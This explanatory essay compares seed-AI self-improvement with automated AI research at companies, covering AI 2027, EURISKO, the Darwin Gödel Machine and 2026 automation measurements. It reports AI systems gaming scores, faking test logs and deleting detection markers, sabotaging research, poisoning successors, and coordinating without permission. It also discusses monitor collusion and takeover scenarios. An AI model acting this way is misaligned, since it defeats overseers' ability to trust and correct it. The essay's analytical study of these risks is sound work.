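# Seed AI and Automated AI Research: Two Takeoff Scenarios Compared

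## Two scenarios in which AI builds better AI

An intelligence explosion is a great acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. The underlying process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI, which is then better at making AI. People who expect an intelligence explosion have described two main scenarios. In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute described a single program that rewrites itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. In the 2020s, many researchers have described an AI company that hands its research over to its own models and then makes years of progress in months.

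Both scenarios go back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

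The argument predicts improvement but not its speed. Each machine may be better at design than the last, but the next improvement may also be harder to find because the easiest discoveries are made first. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described both effects in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers now summarize the balance between them with one number, the returns to research effort, or r. Once AI does all the research, feedback accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. People who expect an intelligence explosion assume that r will stay above 1 for long enough to matter.

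### The program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), called the machine that would set off Good's explosion a "seed AI". It would be designed to understand and improve its own workings. In an early mailing-list post, he described how it would redesign its own source code and architecture, then use its new intelligence to do it again. This would continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology and build whatever it needed.

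The seed AI scenario begins with a long period of human work, because a seed AI needs some intelligence before it can improve anything. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) insisted that this stage could not be skipped. Programmers would have to design a whole set of subsystems, from senses and concepts up to deliberate reasoning, that would work together from the start as a "complete but imbecilic mind". In a February 2002 post, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10%, and making the AI "Friendly", meaning reliably benevolent, the last 10%. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that everyone on the team would need a deep understanding of the problem, and that a part-time volunteer could take on isolated pieces of what would still be a closed-source project.

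At first the AI would help only a little, tuning small parts of itself against simple measures that its programmers supplied. But it would never get bored, and its programmers could give it a sense for code, as people have a sense of sight. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time, and he thought an AI with such a sense might beat people at programming well before it matched them at everything else. The AI's share of the work would then grow in stages until it outdid its programmers.

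Seed AI was supposed to differ from ordinary progress because the improver itself improves. Human culture has grown at an accelerating rate while the brains that produce it have stayed the same, but a seed AI would use each gain in intelligence to find the next. Yudkowsky compared the process to a row of dominoes, in which the size of any one improvement matters less than whether it is enough to trigger the next. He saw no reason for the process to stop at human level, since it would be a strange coincidence if the limit on intelligence were exactly the level of the first species to write computer programs. A project with a striking result might also attract enough money to buy hundreds of times more hardware.

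*Milestones for GISAI*, a planning message from August 2001, has the AI abandon its makers' programming language, rewrite itself in machine code, and proceed to "essentially the Singularity", another name for the intelligence explosion. The design for Friendliness had to be structurally complete before that step. Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and a short takeoff is called "hard" or "fast". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed a takeoff of "weeks or hours" for safety work, much as a bridge designer assumes overweight trucks. He also thought an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. After such a takeoff, the first AI past human level would hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

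Nobody has built a seed AI of this kind, so the scenario rested on reasoning about minds in general. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2002 that he had no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay, or how fast progress would be after it.

### Why the field went another way

During the 2010s the big gains came from neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically from examples, and above all from giving those networks more compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. In 2002 Yudkowsky had classed neural networks as standalone tools that could support the early stages of a mind but not substitute for one, and in its 2010 summary the institute still expected powerful AI to need new insight more than new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence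 Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code where GPT-2 mostly produced gibberish. Neural networks were a poor fit for the idea of a program that gets smarter by reading itself. A network's ability depends on numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read like source code, and producing a new model takes a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months. The wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong at one time carried a warning that self-improvement might be much harder for architectures such as neural networks. Good, however, had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

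### The company that automates its own research

AI companies still needed research as they scaled up. Eth and Davidson split AI progress into compute and software, where software means everything other than compute, including network architectures, training methods, data, and the tools around a model. People at AI companies do the software work, and much of it is programming, which language models turned out to be good at. That made a different loop possible. A company could train an automated AI researcher, an AI system that does the work of a human AI researcher with little or no supervision, and set it to work on the next model.

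The best-known version of this story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the group offered the scenario as a best guess. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research before anything else. *AI 2027* measures the result with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time that experiments take.

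| Date in the story | Model | What it does | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Helps with coding under careful human management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Does most research engineering; each researcher manages a team of copies | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Does all the coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, further trained | Runs most of the research; the best humans still add judgement | 10 |
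| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human at AI research, including the choice of what to study | 50 |

In this scenario, the last skill to be automated is "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. It is hard to train because feedback takes so long to arrive.

In AI 2027, progress speeds up much less than the size of the AI workforce might suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster because extra code brings diminishing returns and experiments need chips. By June the company uses 6% of its compute to run its AI staff and 25% for experiments. Algorithmic progress is now ten times faster, but compute still grows at the ordinary rate. Since algorithms and compute had each supplied about half of past progress,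 overall progress is only about five times faster. OpenBrain puts off giant new training runs and keeps updating its existing models.

Almost all of this happens through internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without releasing it. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, partly because the model seems able to survive and copy itself outside the company, and partly because OpenBrain would rather use it for research. Chinese spies steal it in February. The public gets a cheaper version of Agent-3 in July. By then the models have begun to go wrong. Agent-4 has goals of its own and quietly sabotages the research that might expose them. Weaker AI monitors and probes of Agent-4's internal activity detect signs of a problem, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and in October a committee of company and government people must decide whether to stop using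 the model.

The story splits there into two branches, which co-author Eli Lifland retold in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. If the committee races on, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer kind of model, which works, though nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Lifland said the group also tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but could not make one realistic.

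*AI 2027* combines several sources of faster progress, including ever larger datacenters, while Eth and Davidson isolate one of them. They define a software-only intelligence explosion as one driven by better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It would start with what they call ASARA, AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Soon afterwards, such a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and whether an explosion followed would depend on whether r is above 1. The two serious obstacles they name are that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and that training each new generation could take months. They think plausible workarounds exist for both, since better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed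 for experiments and training runs too. The fixed stock of chips is a simplification, and they think the new chips that would keep arriving in practice make an explosion more likely.

Agent-3 works as staff and improves its successor, and no AI in this loop reads and edits its own mind. Still, the institute's 2010 paper warned that the first AI with humanlike AI research abilities might reach superintelligence before anyone had adequate safety measures, and the same warning would fit in *AI 2027*.

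### Who expects what now

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen work, still expects roughly what *AI 2027* describes, but a little later. In mid-2026 the group judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The group marked some predictions as wrong, including that China's AI projects would merge under the state. Its next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

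The older idea, seed AI, also has supporters. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, interviewed several of them for *Der Spiegel* ("foom" is a word from 2008 for explosive self-improvement). More than twenty years ago, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would prove mathematically which changes to its own code would make it more intelligent, then apply them. He still expects models to overcome the remaining barriers, though he thinks the real leap will come when robots can build more robots. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia wants AI to experiment on its own code and build on whatever works, as evolution does. His startup, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised more than 650 million dollars, and he gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance within two years and 50% within five. Of current proposals, these are the closest to seed AI.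 The institute that came up with the original plan appears to have dropped it, since an editor of the LessWrong wiki marked the entry as out of date for still describing the institute as trying to build one.

AI companies describe something closer to the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic has written that recursive self-improvement is not here yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Its developers say that AI writes more than 80% of their code and that they must check it line by line. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford and then joined OpenAI, sees that checking as the central problem. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and an AI that cannot tell whether its result is any good may stall after one round of the loop. He is unsure whether models will ever improve themselves unaided. His point about checking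 is a good objection to both scenarios, since a seed AI would need to judge its own rewrites just as Agent-3 needs to judge its experiments.

### Speed, secrecy and decisive advantage

The two scenarios share three assumptions, none of which is necessary for an intelligence explosion. One is that the process would be fast. Yudkowsky allowed for superintelligence within weeks or hours, and *AI 2027* has about nine months between fully automated coding and superintelligence. On either timeline, governments and safety researchers would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. But if r falls below 1, or if chips limit how fast experiments can run, the process might take many years.

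Both scenarios assume that secrecy would keep the outside world from seeing the takeoff coming. In 2001 this needed little defence, because a closed project with few people and ordinary computers is easy to hide. OpenBrain is harder to hide because it has some of the largest datacenters in the world, a government contract and spies inside the company. Yet in the story most officials, academics and journalists keep underestimating the pace of progress, because very few of them have access to the newest models.

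The two scenarios also differ in how large a lead the winner gets. In a local takeoff, a single project pulls far ahead of the world, while in a distributed takeoff many projects and the wider economy advance together. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and argued about it at length with the economist Robin Hanson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. The seed AI gets one almost by definition, since nobody else has anything like it. OpenBrain's advantage is less certain. When the committee meets in October 2027, the leading Chinese company is two months behind, and the case for racing on depends on the belief that a two-month lead matters a great deal when a year of algorithmic progress takes a week.

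## What each round of improvement changes

In each round of both scenarios, something intelligent finds a way to improve AI, makes the change, and checks whether it worked. The improved AI then starts the next round. A seed AI would do this by editing its own source code, while in automated AI research, a company's models help to produce a different model. This difference affects how well people can follow the process and where they can interrupt it.

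### One program editing itself

Suppose a seed AI has become able to help develop itself. It picks a part of itself, such as the routine that retrieves memories, and reads the code. It works out what the routine is for, writes a better version, tests it and swaps it in. It then uses its improved memory when choosing what to work on next. Nobody has to build anything between rounds, because the same program finishes one round and starts the next.

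In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky called the start of this process "self-encapsulation". Once the AI has improved a component, that component is partly the AI's work and partly the programmers'. Anything that later makes the AI smarter, including a programmer's work on another part, may allow it to improve the component again. Yudkowsky expected little from this at first. The second improvement may not lead to a third, and while the AI has worked on only a few small components, the knock-on gains will add much less than the programmers do. Each gain spreads further as the AI reworks more of the system.

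He expected the later stages to behave unlike anything in history because they would involve strong rather than weak self-improvement. Any improvement process has an improver and some material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the material builds up. Evolution worked on the genes of early humans in this way, and human brains then worked on culture, which sped up because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge. In strong self-improvement, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because the material it works on is its own code.

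Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI would not necessarily grow as fast as culture has. Culture grew exponentially because an already powerful intelligence was working on it. A seed AI would start out very weak, so its progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster later. He wrote that recursive self-improvement would be a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

Ordinary software can work on itself and improve very little. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and some compilers also speed up the code they translate. Programmers can run such a compiler on its own code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and that after a few more passes the gains would stop. The compiler gets faster but no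 better at finding improvements. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at getting better. Under his definition, buying more memory doesn't count but inventing a faster kind of memory does. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

Yudkowsky described the stages between a compiler and a true seed AI by how well the AI understands its own code. At the compiler's level, it can rewrite code but cannot change the algorithm. A somewhat better AI understands what a piece of code is for, so it can recognize when two different programs do the same job. Next, it can trace a result it cares about, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to the algorithm responsible, and can then invent and test alternatives. Finally, it understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can add a new kind of mental process. Even then, its inventions might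 be worse than what the programmers had already written. The important change comes when an improvement makes the AI smart enough to notice improvements it could not see before.

The proposed sense for code was meant to help a fairly dim AI get through these stages. It would cover a simplified language for teaching the AI basic ideas, the internal languages of its thought processes, the programming language of its source code, and eventually the machine code of its hardware. The AI could then examine itself at every level, whereas people can think about their thoughts but cannot observe their neurons or watch themselves form a memory.

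Yudkowsky also suggested that all of this might happen inside a single mind, since perhaps no project would ever choose to split its hardware among several AIs. People solve hard problems in teams because no individual can grow a larger brain, but a project with more hardware could give it all to one AI. He wrote that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. The single AI could also run several lines of thought at once to get a second opinion.

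### EURISKO and where it stopped

Twenty years earlier, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had built a program that did some of this. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the program consisted largely of heuristics, rules of thumb with a condition and an action. One was to try generalizing an operation that had often succeeded. EURISKO could also apply heuristics to other heuristics and so produce new ones, including heuristics for finding heuristics.

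Lenat gives an example of a full round. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so EURISKO tried to generalize it by replacing an AND with an OR in the condition that decided when it might be relevant. The new version met this condition much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. It permanently kept two rules. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and the other was a variant of a rule against generalizing the condition that decides when a heuristic might be relevant.

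EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller TCS, a war game in which players design fleets under several hundred pages of rules. It won the 1981 tournament, and after the organizers changed the rules, it won again in 1982. Lenat admitted that it had found loopholes and had learned little about real naval design. Under one rule, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

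Its attempts to edit its own code went much worse. Lenat had put the program's control structure, which decides what to work on next, into a form that EURISKO could modify. He reports that the modifications "always resulted in bugs", which he blames on the program's limited knowledge of programming. EURISKO also found that one equality test was faster than another and began to substitute it throughout its code. A few of these substitutions helped, but most caused bugs because the two tests are not interchangeable. Lenat concluded that almost any random change to a large program breaks something.

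Lenat got better results by changing how the program stored its heuristics. At first each one was a couple of large blocks of code, and small changes to them almost always produced rubbish. Over six years he broke the blocks into many small pieces with labelled purposes, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. A small change to one of these pieces often produced another useful heuristic. The sense for code that Yudkowsky describes addresses the same difficulty, since a program can edit itself well only if it has some understanding of the code it is changing.

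One of the first heuristics EURISKO invented also cheated. It quickly reached almost the highest possible score, which excited Lenat until he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Tricks like this were hard to prevent in general because the heuristics could modify any safeguard Lenat added to the code. He eventually created a small layer of protected code that the rest of the program could not change.

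EURISKO never took off. According to LessWrong, Lenat left it running at night and removed errors and unpromising heuristics by hand in the morning, and he had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for each new subject. After about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it had considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. These heuristics did not make EURISKO good enough at finding more heuristics to continue without Lenat. He thought it needed general knowledge and went on to build Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that hardly anyone had reused EURISKO's design, though he acknowledged that reports of its success might be mildly exaggerated. Its source code was found in a Stanford archive only after Lenat's death in 2023.

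### A company training a successor

At an AI company, a round begins with a finished model. The company has many copies of it look for improvements to the software that produces models. One copy might propose a new layout for the network, another a better way to filter the training data, and a third a faster version of a routine that runs on thousands of chips. Each copy writes the code for its idea, trains a small model with it and compares the result with a model trained the old way. The company combines the changes that work and starts a large training run. If the resulting model passes its tests, it takes over the research.

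Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, describes AI research as mostly a grinding search for small and medium-sized improvements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that together these improvements let the same amount of compute do about four times as much each year. This work suits AI models because an experiment can show whether a change helped.

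In this loop, a model helps write the recipe for training another model instead of changing its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it can do. In Yudkowsky's terms, self-improvement is weak within a generation, because the same model keeps improving the recipe, and strong between generations, because a smarter model helps write the next one. Gains in intelligence therefore come in steps, though companies can blur the steps by training an existing model further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as one way to avoid waiting for a new training run.

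In 2015, Yampolskiy asked what the "self" in self-improvement refers to if a program replaces most of its source code in each generation. He suggested that such a program is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. He also distinguished direct self-improvement, where the system makes all the changes, from indirect self-improvement, where people or other AIs take part. Today's AI companies still rely on the indirect kind, and how close they are to the direct kind depends on how much of their research AI already does.

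An automated researcher is trying to improve abilities stored in a model's weights, and it can learn very little about them from the training code, even though current models read such code about as fluently as Yudkowsky hoped. A seed AI would know what a routine was for before rewriting it, whereas an automated researcher has to train a model to find out what a change does. It also cannot easily improve one ability in isolation, since a change to the training recipe can affect everything the successor does.

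A training run can take three months or more. Before it, the company decides which research directions get chips and when to start. Afterward, it decides whether to trust the finished model with its research. Hyperdimensional argues that chip allocation will remain a matter of bureaucracy and office politics, and that this is much harder to automate than coding. The bureaucracy may also be the loop's main safety feature, since a committee can refuse to approve the next run, while a seed AI that rewrote itself overnight would give people no chance to refuse.

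### One mind or many copies

Yudkowsky's guess that a project would put all its hardware into one AI has proved wrong. Developers fix a model's size when they train it. Extra chips can then let the model think longer about a problem but cannot make it larger, so the obvious use for them is to run more copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as today's models, a single leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

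The chimpanzee argument still has some force. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have. Chan and colleagues also point out that extra researchers duplicate one another's work and that important research can be hard to divide up. Companies accept these limits during a round, then spend heavily on a training run to get a smarter model for the next.

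A single mind should also have an advantage in sharing what it learns. In a 2008 essay from the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that run the same source code and see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so the two end up thinking in effectively different languages and would have difficulty exchanging knowledge directly unless someone designed a common one. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble, and a change to one AI's code would be of little use to another. He took this as a reason to expect a single coherent system to take off, with its improvements staying inside it, though he allowed a possible exception for AIs deliberately built to share within a family of identical code.

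Copies of a language model come close to that exception. They start with identical weights, so they share the same concept of an apple and nearly everything else. A copy doesn't automatically pass on what it learns on a job, but it can write down its findings, and the others will understand the words in the same way. The company can also add the lessons to the successor's training data, so that every copy of the successor has them. This is slower than having one memory, but it removes most of the obstacle that Yudkowsky described.

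### Systems that do rewrite their own code

A few recent systems look more like a seed AI. The closest is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in 2025. It is named after Schmidhuber's proposed self-rewriting machine, but it uses tests instead of mathematical proofs. The system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the agent examines problems it failed to solve, proposes a change to its own code, and makes it. Versions that still work go into an archive, and later rounds can build on any of them, including mediocre ones that turn out to lead to better versions. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. The agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had added a step that generates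 several solutions and picks one.

It also cheated in much the same way as EURISKO. One version faked a log of tests it hadn't run. When the researchers asked the system to fix this, another version deleted the markers they were using to detect the fakes.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can speed up the production of its successors, but it doesn't rewrite itself. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it, Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system builds on the versions that score highest. One of the programs was part of the software that trains Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to carry out a particular matrix multiplication, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. This example shows that AI can improve the process that makes AI, but that each gain can be small.

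In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small-scale version of the company loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model has become better at predicting text it has not seen. The agent then tries another edit, and can continue all night.

| System | What the AI changes | What it leaves alone |
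|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its own heuristics and parts of its code | A small protected layer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The Python code around its language model | The model's weights, the tests, and the method for choosing which version to build on |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that people give it, including some of Gemini's training code | The problem and the scoring |
| autoresearch | The training code of a small model | Its own weights, the small model's data, and the test |

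In the three recent systems, the model that proposes the changes is no smarter at the end than at the beginning. Better tools can help it use its intelligence more fully, as the Darwin Gödel Machine shows, but a fixed model will presumably run out of useful changes to propose at some point. Somebody then has to train a better model to go further, which returns the process to the company's loop. All three systems also rely on a test that people chose, which is sensible given what EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine did when they could influence their own scores.

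### Whether goals survive a round

A seed AI would have to keep its goals through every rewrite, and there is good reason to think it would try. An AI that wants something can expect to get less of it if its future self wants something else, so it should be careful to pass its goals on. But this would protect bad goals just as well as good ones, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the design for Friendliness in place before takeoff. He argued in a 2008 essay that people would have to craft the first superintelligence carefully and could not "trust to luck and later correction".

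An AI that wants to keep its goal may still fail to do so. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle. Suppose an AI approves a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe, and the successor acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. To conclude that those actions really are safe, the AI has to assume that anything the successor can prove is true. If both use the same system of logic, the AI would be vouching for all of its own proofs, and Löb's theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can do that. The AI could still trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then the logic would get weaker with each generation.

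Companies avoid this obstacle because nobody tries to prove anything about the successor. They also don't pass goals on as a seed AI would. If a company trains a new model from scratch, the model's weights start as random numbers, and any goals it ends up with come from the training data and the feedback it receives. In each round, people can therefore test the new model, compare it with the old one, change the training and try again, or discard the model. None of this requires the old model to have had the right goals, whereas a seed AI with a flaw in its goals would have reason to protect the flaw.

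The weakness in this arrangement is that the old model does much of the work of building its successor. It may write the training data, grade the successor's answers, and program the tests meant to catch problems. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* does this on purpose. A model with bad habits could also do it unintentionally, by rewarding the same habits when it grades its successor's answers.

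However, a misaligned model would find it harder than a misaligned seed AI to pass its goals to its successor. It couldn't copy them directly, because it cannot read weights any better than its developers can. It would have to influence the successor through data, grades and code, which people can inspect, and it could not be sure that the attempt had worked. The developers could not be sure either, because they cannot look inside the finished model to identify its goals.

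The chance to check also matters less if nobody can use it. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunities and expertise to find problems. They also say that the latest models are already harder to oversee than earlier ones. Companies will be tempted to have some copies monitor the others, which works only if the monitors don't side with the copies they watch. Chan and colleagues cite an incident that the independent evaluator METR investigated in August 2026 as evidence that many copies can act together without permission. In that incident, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated over a makeshift message board. Coordinating on a single task is very different from conspiring to shape a successor, but the incident does mean that developers should not assume their monitors are independent just because they run as separate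 copies.

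## How much of the research AI does itself

As people do less of the work of building AI models, they have fewer chances to catch a flawed one. During 2026 the leading AI companies and a few outside groups began to measure how much of that work people still do. Their figures are hard to compare because some count lines of code, some count hours, and some rely on an AI model to judge the work. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper supplies a common scale, since he tried to predict how an AI would take over its own development.

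### From compiler to parity

Yudkowsky listed four stages, comparing the AI's contribution at each with its programmers'. He then admitted that the list looked unfinished and sketched two more, in which the AI first equals and then exceeds the programmers. He had left them off because the field treated the subject as taboo. The terms "strongly" and "weakly" programmer-dominated are his; the other names here are for convenience.

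| Stage | What the AI contributes | What the programmers contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler level | Faster code with the same design | All of the design |
| Minor help | Improvements to a handful of parts it understands | Nearly everything; the AI's work shows progress but barely speeds it up |
| Strongly programmer-dominated | A large share of the work, perhaps including work the system cannot run without | Almost all the creativity that moves the whole system forward |
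| Weakly programmer-dominated | Roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers | Better improvements, or more of them because they have more time |
| Parity (unlisted) | About as much progress as the programmers | About as much progress as the AI |
| AI-dominated (unlisted) | More progress than the programmers | A shrinking share |

The most useful distinction for 2026 is between strong and weak domination. Programmers still dominate strongly when an AI does nine-tenths of the work, as long as the ideas that move the whole system forward are theirs. Their domination becomes weak once the AI has ideas of the same kind, even if its ideas are worse on average. Yudkowsky thought programmers might also keep an edge because there were many of them or because the AI ran slowly. Neither reason applies now that a company can run thousands of fast copies of a model, so any edge people still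 have must come from the quality of their ideas.

Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass humans at routine work first, as optimizing compilers already had. A compiler can outperform a human programmer at low-level code because it puts far more effort into each line, and he thought a more advanced AI would apply the same brute effort to higher levels of design. He expected its strengths and weaknesses to be too different from a person's for it to match human ability evenly across tasks.

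### Who writes the code

The best-known measurement is the share of code that AI writes. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code.

The 80% is the share of lines reaching production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It probably understates the true share, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

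The bigger problem is that lines of code vary widely in value. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of very low-value code.

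Still, at least some of the extra code is useful. For a year, Anthropic's staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. Many thought its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. Anthropic also ran an automated Claude reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

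Other companies have been vaguer, and the statements from OpenAI and Google that Chan and colleagues quote don't give a share. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

An AI that writes most of a company's production code provides much more than minor help. But the code figures can't distinguish strong from weak domination, because they don't record who had the idea.

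### Research with little supervision

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to Yudkowsky's question. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Chan and colleagues, reports that the share of research and development work AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

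This measure covers research as well as code, and it accounts for how much people had to steer. Its weaknesses are that the company assesses its own work and that "high-level" supervision is a matter of judgement. A researcher who sets a goal and looks at the result a day later has supervised at a high level, but may have supplied most of the value if the goal was a clever one.

A measure like this also needs a list of the tasks that make up AI research. The research group Epoch AI drafted one in June 2026 in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after a US government database that breaks jobs into tasks. The paper argues that forecasters mostly extrapolate things that are easy to measure, instead of how close AI is to doing AI research itself. Epoch AI sorted the work of a leading company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates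 it. The ratings are its staff's opinions, and it asked readers to point out missing tasks. Even a complete list would not show how much each task should count, since an hour spent deciding which idea gets the chips can matter more than a month of routine engineering.

Even when AI does the work, people sometimes have to step in. Chan and colleagues note that current systems at times disobey instructions, cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work, or fail to finish a task. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Measures of AI's share of completed work, such as Anthropic's 26%, don't count these failures.

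### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes.

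AI models' time horizons, the length of the tasks they can manage, have grown quickly. By Anthropic's account of METR's results, Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours a year after that. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. If that continued, the best public models would reach tasks of nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

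A 50% success rate is low for work that people have to rely on. Anthropic points out that the trend looks the same at 80%, though the horizons are shorter. The new tasks also have checkable answers, and most of METR's tasks involve software. On its coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. METR also saw improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but a horizon measured on checkable tasks doesn't automatically apply to them.

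Tasks that are long enough are also getting harder to find. Before the new set, METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what its tests could measure. Anthropic also said in its August 2026 risk report, according to the investor news feed Webull, that its own most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. A horizon measured in weeks will be expensive to check, because testers will have to pay skilled people to work on tasks for weeks just to see how long they take.

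### A fixed score and an open question

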